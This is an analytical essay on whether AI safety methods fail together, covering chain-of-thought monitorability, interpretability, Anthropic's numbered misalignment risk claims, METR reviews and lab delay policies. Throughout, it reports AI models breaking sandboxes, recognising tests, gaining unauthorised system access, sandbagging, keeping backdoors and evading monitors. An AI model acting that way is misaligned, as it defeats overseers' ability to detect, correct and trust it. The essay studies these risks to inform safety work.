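### Evidence that methods fail together

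Training methods have failed together in at least one experiment, which Dung and Mai cite. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied a model with a backdoor, which made it misbehave only when a trigger appeared in its prompt. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination. These methods correct a model in the situations its trainers think to include, so all three can miss a trigger nobody has thought of. But the researchers planted this backdoor, so the experiment does not show how often such a fault would arise naturally.

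Behavioural tests can share a cause of failure too. A model that recognises one test may recognise the next, so a lab with ten sets of tests could get ten misleading results. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, illustrate the difficulty. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used something outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

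Recognising the test could therefore explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, while voicing less suspicion.

Interpretability lets Anthropic study evaluation awareness even when the model doesn't mention suspecting a test. An investigator with white-box tools reviews each transcript from the company's automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scores the findings. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum user cheema (2026) collected these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders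 therefore can't tell how far to discount the good results.

OpenAI has a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. Six days after releasing the model, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability. It advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings about test awareness and the limitations of its monitoring. A lab that responds to weak tests by relying more on monitoring needs to know whether the tests and the monitoring fail for the same reason.

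General capability is probably the broadest shared cause of failure. Anthropic's argument that its models pose little misalignment risk has eight main claims, and Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2's greater capabilities weakened three of them. These three, as stated in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from unknown misalignment limited to certain contexts is low.

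Anthropic replied that its conclusions had more support than they needed, and Mowshowitz basically agrees for now. Extra support protects a conclusion well when a single claim is weak, but less well when one cause weakens several claims a little with each new model, because the extra support may weaken too.

### The decline of readable reasoning

Labs rely on monitoring a model's chain of thought, which can sometimes detect a planned action before the model takes it. A cause that also affects other methods can quickly weaken this one.

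In July 2025, about 40 researchers endorsed chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle. The researchers, who included Pachocki, Nanda and Hubinger, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other organisations. They gave the same warning even though they worked at competing labs and some of them disagree about interpretability.

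Three months later, a Google DeepMind team proposed a way to track the problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides monitorability into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text includes everything a person would need to reach the same answer. An AI model scored both. The team deliberately damaged some chains of thought to check that the scores fell, then scored several frontier models on hard benchmarks. The models did well, but the scores measure how readable the models are by default, and the team warned that this does not replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

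*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) set out what a lab would need to base a safety argument on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Models would have to keep reasoning in text that a monitor can understand, or the lab would need another model to translate it. The lab would also have to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe without writing any reasoning down. Both conditions become harder to meet if models can do more difficult work internally.

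By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as the better aligned of the two. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

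These two results are compatible. Most of the worrying evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do, while the fall in flags is evidence about what it tends to do. But a lab needs a monitor most when training has failed to make a model behave well, and in that case a monitor would be less useful for Astra than for Sol. If OpenAI's monitors also read the chain of thought to decide what to flag, a model whose chain of thought reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

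The evidence about Mythos 5.2 is less direct. Because the model is skilled at solving problems without written reasoning, a monitor can rely less on the text, even if everything the model writes is readable and honest. More broadly, UK AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026).

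In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) used two indirect measures of monitorability: how capable a model is without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the one it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can increase its control over its chain of thought, and so can training on text written by other models. The researchers consider both measures imperfect but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

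In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum user draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing their reasoning down. If this is right, part of the decline is a side effect of ordinary improvements to models. A lab could avoid that part only by giving up some capability, so the safety tax applies here too.

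Labs can prevent some of the damage, though. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes mistakes like the one OpenAI found in its own training. Such mistakes can make a model's reasoning misleading, and later models could partly inherit the problem if a lab starts their training with the affected model's reasoning. One error could then weaken the same check in several generations of models. Redwood notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk report, so preserving it was not a top priority.

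Some of the lost readability may also be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. This stage does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy a particular monitor. Monitoring improved in all three test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. This is encouraging, but the problems in those models were known and deliberately created. A frontier model's reasoning could be uninformative because the model no longer needs to write much down, and the extra training would then have to work against its ability to reason without doing so.

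### Can white-box methods replace what is lost?

White-box methods are a plausible hedge because they read a model's activations, which exist whether or not the model writes anything. If a model solves a problem internally, a monitor has less text to read, but a probe may have just as much activity to measure. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring as one alternative to relying on visible reasoning alone. Anthropic has already used white-box tools to measure test awareness in Mythos 5.2, which provided evidence that behaviour alone could not.

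Interpretability has a mixed record so far, and several things could weaken both it and chain-of-thought monitoring at once. One is that chains of thought could reveal less. Interpretability researchers often start from a suspicious transcript, so they would have fewer transcripts to work from and less reliable labels for training their probes. The white-box tools would still run, but they would be suited to detecting problems that were already known.

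Training a model until its written reasoning and internal readings both look acceptable would also make both unreliable as tests. Amodei's advice to keep interpretability tools out of training would preserve the internal readings as a test even if the written reasoning no longer worked as one.

A change of architecture could also make different methods fail together. Draganover mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Such a network can do more internal computation before producing each word, so it would need less written reasoning. Researchers might also have to adapt tools they built for ordinary networks, so the hedge could be unavailable just when the lab needed it.

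Bakker and Anwar's results are slight evidence that chain-of-thought monitors and probes are linked. On models whose reasoning had not been degraded, their training helped both methods predict unsafe responses. Since one change improved both, another could make both worse. Their experiment doesn't show how strong the link is, and a lab would learn more by checking whether the two methods miss the same cases.

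To do that, the lab could take the planted problems its chain-of-thought monitor missed and count how many the probe catches. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of all cases and the probe misses 30%. If they fail independently, both miss 3% of cases. But if the probe catches only a fifth of the cases the monitor missed, both miss 8%. The probe then adds very little, which the lab could not tell from the probe's overall catch rate of 70%.

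Monitoring a model's actions offers some protection if both methods fail. A monitor can record which files an agent changes or which systems it contacts even if nobody can interpret the agent's reasoning or activations, though subtle sabotage may look like ordinary work. Access limits go further because they can block actions that nobody has recognised as harmful. However, if the same AI model reads the reasoning, interprets the activations and reviews the actions, a flaw in that model can make all three checks fail.

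### Choosing methods that fail differently

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that resembles the techniques a lab already has. Suppose a lab's main check misses 10 of every 100 dangerous cases, and the lab can add only one more check. A similar check catches 90 of the 100 cases but only 2 of the 10 that the main check missed, so 8 still get through. A very different check catches only 50 of the 100, but these include 5 of the 10 missed cases, so 5 get through. The lab should choose the very different check, even though it catches fewer cases on its own.

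The advantage is larger when a shared cause dominates the risk. In the five-method example, the chance of joint failure would stay at 0.02 even if the lab eliminated each method's separate failures or added any number of methods with the same weakness. Adding a sixth method that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 0.01. The lab does not need to be certain that the reasons are unrelated, because a 10% chance that the shared cause also defeats the new method would raise the chance of joint failure only to 0.011.

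A lab can achieve the same reduction by making the shared cause half as likely. This is a good reason to fund such work even though it produces no new safeguard. Examples include writing tests that models don't recognise as tests and preventing accidental training on the chain of thought. Dung and Mai similarly consider generalization one of the most pressing subjects for research, because it threatens six of their seven techniques.

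A check that differs from the others still helps little if it catches few cases. One that catches 5% of cases at random would leave an average of 9.5 of the 10 missed cases undetected, which is worse than the similar check in the example. Independent checks also raise more false alarms. If five checks each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, 23% of safe models will set off at least one false alarm when the checks' errors are independent, compared with 5% when the errors always coincide. A lab that holds a model back after any warning will therefore face more unnecessary delays with independent checks, and a lab that gets used to explaining warnings away will lose much of the protection those checks provide.

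Some methods also cannot be used together. Human feedback, AI feedback, the weak-to-strong method and representation engineering fit the way labs train models now. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its skills and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new kind of system. Dung and Mai see value in keeping such methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if models trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down, a lab could switch to a design that makes this less likely. But a reserve method is useful only if the lab has developed it far enough to switch in time, and the methods that differ most from current practice need the most preparation.

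## What do the labs' safety arguments rest on today?

The labs' safety arguments for current models rest mainly on the claim that these models could not cause a catastrophe without somebody noticing. Alignment training and interpretability also support the arguments, but less than the labs' long-term plans might suggest. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a good case to study because it divides the argument into numbered claims and gives the company's confidence in each.

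### How Anthropic's argument works

The argument covers two models as they were on 15 July 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic considers only deliberate harm by a model that has access to an organisation's systems, such as altering the results of safety research in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company lists eight ways this could happen, including planting flaws in code to help future misaligned models, escaping the company's control, and undermining government decisions.

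Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it has already seen or has reason to expect. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, so tests should have plenty of chances to reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

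| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

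Claim 1, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", supports most of the ratings in the table but is not listed there. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the danger well enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately caused misalignment is low.

Anthropic concludes from these claims that the risk is low. It had rated the risk "very low" in February, and most press coverage led with the change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that these ratings have strict definitions and says he would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

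### The evidence for each claim

A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain its models. The company tests whether a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, leave something out of its chain of thought, disguise its actions, or misbehave only at selected moments. Its models do these things badly. In a similar test of earlier models, a model had to keep a password secret while an investigator questioned it for more than 100 turns. hugobowne reports in *Covert Capabilities* that none of the models did this reliably.

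This evidence is weak because a model with strong covert capabilities might fail the tests on purpose. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, and he is somewhat reassured by natural language autoencoders, which can show whether a model recognises a test without saying so.

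For Claim 2, Anthropic relies on misbehaviour it has already observed. It considers some of this concerning but thinks the models were trying too hard to complete their tasks rather than pursuing hidden aims. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during testing by UK AISI.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481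 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The wider search supports Claim 2 because it found the four known cases again and no worse ones. But it shows that a real incident can go unnoticed for about seven months, which matters for any claim that Anthropic would catch misbehaviour in time to prevent harm.

Claim 3 has four lines of evidence, and Anthropic rates each one separately.

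| Evidence | Anthropic's reasoning | How likely is severe pervasive misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | Similar training produced no sign of it | Unlikely |
| Models that researchers deliberately misaligned | Ordinary training is unlikely to go so wrong, and the results were not subtle | Somewhat unlikely |
| How the current models were trained | Such a broad fault would probably have shown itself during training | Somewhat unlikely |
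| Alignment assessment | The audits gave it many chances to appear | Unlikely |

The attack on Hugging Face reduced Anthropic's confidence in the second line. The fourth depends on models not having learned to do well on the assessment itself. Anthropic thinks it's unlikely that they have, but Claude raised this concern when Anthropic asked it to review the argument, and Mowshowitz has raised it too.

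The evidence for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, because testers have fewer chances to see a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to turn such a fault into a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so.

Claim 5 relies on monitoring. Anthropic expects that a model trying to cause harm would usually need several attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors can see them, and that the company would detect at least one and respond. If monitors see a share m of attempts and recognise a share d of those they see, the chance of catching at least one of n independent attempts is

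1 − (1 − m × d)ⁿ

If m and d are both one-half, Anthropic would catch a single attempt with probability 0.25, but would catch at least one of ten attempts with probability 0.94. The argument is therefore much stronger against a model that makes many clumsy attempts than against one that can wait for a good opportunity. It is also weaker for sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work), which is hard to detect even when it happens often. Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

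Anthropic is less confident in Claim 6, that it could limit the harm from pervasive misalignment it did not know about. Mowshowitz rejects this claim, arguing that if such misalignment had escaped every test, the company would probably not have prevented its effects either.

### Applying the removal test

Interpretability is the kind of evidence Anthropic's case could most easily do without. It contributes mainly to the alignment assessment, the fourth line of evidence for Claim 3. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's earlier case for Claude Opus 4.6, described that model's assessment as using both simulated scenarios and interpretability. Without interpretability, Anthropic would still have the other three lines, its tests of covert capabilities, and its monitors.

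Without interpretability, Anthropic would know less about how often its models silently recognise tests, so it would have to trust its behavioural results less. "Very unlikely" in Claim 3 might have to become "unlikely". The overall rating could well stay the same, because Claim 8 already prevents it from falling below "low". Judging by the structure of the argument, interpretability was useful to the safety case for the July models but was not a central bet.

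Removing behavioural evidence would damage the safety argument far more. Anthropic measures covert capabilities by watching what models do when it asks them to hide something. Its confidence in earlier models comes largely from their behaviour, and its monitoring relies on what models write and do. That would leave only interpretability and general arguments about training, which could not support the present conclusion. Anthropic rates the two training arguments only "somewhat unlikely".

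Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1, on limited covert capability, were false. Most of those claims take the absence of alarming evidence as a sign of safety, which makes sense only if a misaligned model would have produced such evidence.

How much clean safety checks lower the chance of misalignment depends on whether a misaligned model could hide from all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned before anyone examines it, and four independent checks would each give a clean result for every aligned model but for only half of misaligned ones. If all four are clean, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1.5%. But if a misaligned model could hide from all four, the chance would remain 20%.

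The same ability would help the model evade safeguards. If the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent also rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk in Anthropic's formula would be about 26 times as high. Claims 3 and 6 would both fail for the same reason, so they are not independent protections.

This argument therefore depends on models having limited ability to act covertly, much as a research plan depends on its central bet. Unlike a research bet, however, a lab cannot make this limit hold by funding it. The labs are funding research that makes models more capable, and some of that research will probably also make models better at hiding things.

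### METR's review

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

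Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher level of risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the methods would have produced it even when the risk was higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public report are therefore likely to trust Claim 5 too much.

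Similarly, an inspector might agree that a bridge is safe because only cyclists use it, but find the calculations of its strength inadequate. That agreement would be little evidence of whether the bridge could hold trucks.

METR's review was relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of the report, with no independent investigation. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions.

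Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Critics still question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic also says its conclusions have more support than they need. That is less convincing if METR is right, because much of the extra support may also depend on its models' limited capability.

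Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that no company's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She also argues that most of the claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing new evidence before they try to verify the companies' claims. By her standard, Anthropic's numbered claims are a useful start, but readers still need the data behind them.

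### When limited capability stops being enough

For more than a year, Anthropic's safety arguments have relied partly on its models' limited capabilities. In its first sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) offered strong reassurance only about harms that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

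The particular limits have changed since then. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on its models being poor at long software projects and at reasoning without writing it down. By April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview was examining unwritten reasoning, secret-keeping, and the ability to act carefully and decisively. Mowshowitz's account of the August evidence mentions unwritten reasoning again but not long software projects, probably because models had become too good at them for this limit to be reassuring.

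*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows roughly tenfold in a year. At that rate, a harmful plan that requires ten times as much work as today's models can manage would become feasible in about 12 months.

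That does not predict when Claim 1 will fail, because a model that succeeds half the time at ordinary work may still be far too unreliable for a secret plan that one mistake would expose. Covert skills may also improve more slowly than general ones. In the password test, the older Claude Opus 4.6 kept the secret for longer than the more capable Mythos Preview.

Safety arguments that depend on a model making mistakes can weaken suddenly, because a modest improvement in reliability can make an unlikely catastrophe likely. Suppose a catastrophic plan has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the plan in 11% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 60%. Poor reasoning without a chain of thought is the limit that has lasted longest in Anthropic's arguments, but Mythos 5.2 has improved considerably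 on it too.

The August report's section on automated research shows more clearly when Anthropic must rely on other evidence. It includes a test in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers once had to solve. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The company's early warning threshold is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress.

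In August, Anthropic believed it had not quite reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic regards crossing it as a warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

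Even so, the threshold matters for the research agendas because Anthropic plans to have systematic alignment assessments by the time models reach it. It plans for these assessments to make meaningful use of interpretability and for red teams to have tried to defeat them. If METR's suspicion is correct, that evidence was due by July 2026. Anthropic had most of it in some form by October, but had tested its alignment arguments less than it had planned in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

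The misalignment argument would be easier to trust if it had a similar threshold. Anthropic could name a score on its tests of covert capabilities above which it would stop counting Claim 1 as support. If a model scored higher, Anthropic would have to show that it is safe using methods that still work when the model can hide its intentions.

### What OpenAI and Google rely on

For some dangers, OpenAI can no longer argue that its models are safe because their capabilities are limited. In November 2026, it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public after finding that it meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that it responded by expanding its monitoring for misalignment, strengthening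 containment during internal training and testing, and restricting access to the least limited versions.

OpenAI's case therefore relies more openly on safeguards than Anthropic's does. Safeguarding gets harder with each model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also warns that a model could corrupt research in ways that look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose its value where it matters most.

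The two companies' arguments overlap more than they appear to. A monitor works partly because the model cannot hide its behavior well enough to evade it, so OpenAI's reliance on monitoring also depends on the model's limited ability to act covertly. The argument that "we would catch the model doing this" is therefore less independent of the argument that "the model cannot do this" than the wording suggests.

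METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. METR found that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down, according to a summary of the work in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). Monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios. The study did not assess indirect ways of undermining human control.

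METR found that limited capability was part of the reason for reassurance across the four companies, including Google. Because the finding covers the companies together, it cannot show whether Google is safer than the others. Google DeepMind had anticipated in its 2025 plan that limited capability might not remain a reason for reassurance.

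## What would the labs do if the central bet failed?

If the research a lab depends on is late, the lab will probably delay its next model by weeks or months and then decide again. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. OpenAI has proposed an industry-wide limit tied to progress in alignment research, but the limit isn't in force.

### Five kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What triggers it | Who decides | How long it lasts | Does it bind the lab? |
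|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to an agenda held in reserve | Evidence that the main agenda is failing | Research managers | Years, if the reserve agenda is immature | No |
| Restrict a model's use | A bad test result or an incident | The lab, or a regulator with the power to do so | Until safeguards improve | Only if a law requires it |
| Delay training or release | Safety work that is behind schedule | The lab's leaders | Weeks or months so far | Only if a law requires it |
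| Spend a lead over rivals | A dangerous capability that rivals don't have yet | The leading lab | Until the nearest rival catches up | No |
| Call for outside limits | Danger that one lab cannot handle alone | Governments, or all the labs together | As long as the limit stands | Yes, if someone enforces it |

Only the reserve agenda could replace the missing part of a safety argument. The other options give a lab more time, but if it delays a model without developing a second method, it may face the same problem when the delay ends.

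Restricting a model's use protects well against misuse by outsiders, but less well against a misaligned model, which can still act inside the lab and help build its successor. A delay also protects against a misaligned model if the lab postpones training, but only while the lab stays ahead of its competitors.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first costly delay came before it had a policy on delaying releases. In the summer of 2022, Amodei decided not to release the first Claude because he feared setting off a race, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway.

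In 2023, Anthropic said that in its pessimistic scenario it would fall back on gathering the evidence and warning others. It did not say what finding would trigger the warning, which would work only if somebody acted on it.

The first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, was more definite. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it defined levels of model capability and the protections each one required. If a model reached a level before those protections were ready, Anthropic committed to pausing until they were.

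The policy affected a release in February 2025. Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready, might help people make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, although competitors were about to release their own models and he was closing a large investment round. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that if the necessary protections had not been ready, the policy would have required Anthropic to deliberately weaken the model or postpone it.

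The rule was least specific where alignment research mattered most. Anthropic had spelled out the protections for the lower levels but left those for AI Safety Level 4 and above largely undefined. Amodei later cited models at those levels as an example of where interpretability "brain scans" would matter. Without a description of the protections, Anthropic would find it hard to keep its promise to wait for them.

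Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial took so much time that more powerful models existed by the end.
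- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Politicians had instead given priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Protections beyond one company's reach.** The think tank RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

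Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that the company calls nonbinding and publicly grades itself on. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, some of which outside experts must review.

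Competition was part of the reasoning too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reported a company statement that also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Critics argue that Anthropic can now release anything it can justify to itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to it. He also thought the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on how the company uses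 models internally.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is. The old commitment was useful because it meant that continuing would at least hurt Anthropic's reputation. It also settled doubtful cases, since Anthropic applied the stricter protections when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under a system of overall judgments, doubt can count for or against caution.

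But the commitment was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. While it was in force, Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about a week. In 2026, the company held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it probably lost a large part of a several-month lead as a result. Most of that delay came after Anthropic had dropped the commitment. The comparison shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a substantial setback without a rule requiring it, but not that voluntary restraint works better than a rule, because the models had also become more dangerous.

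### The delay of November 2026

Amodei announced the latest delay on 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that no incident prompted the decision. The company wanted more time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model operates.

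Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Before adopting major changes to its algorithms, it also plans to assess whether they would make models harder to monitor. This could protect the readable reasoning that it would otherwise have to replace.

Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei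 wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company.

Lifland and his colleagues have estimated how much time each measure would gain. They used two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, used throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
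| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

They estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although they think their model slightly understates the effect. The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects accumulate. All these figures are medians of wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that it covers every incremental improvement.

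The delay is worth more than the days gained, because the additional staff could make the next model safer even if it arrives at almost the same time. In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work. That could fix many security flaws and improve the monitoring of a training run, but it is unlikely to complete a research agenda that needs several more years.

Anthropic has also not published criteria for ending the delay. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company that wants to train the model therefore also judges whether the safety work is good enough.

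Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. It also points out that the delay was not new, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but only Anthropic can decide what counts as the capability research it forbids during the 14 days and what counts as the safety research it allows.

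Embedded evaluators, such as the METR staff Anthropic has agreed to admit, could check both. OpenAI has made the same commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the companies have done some good but have not fully kept their promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

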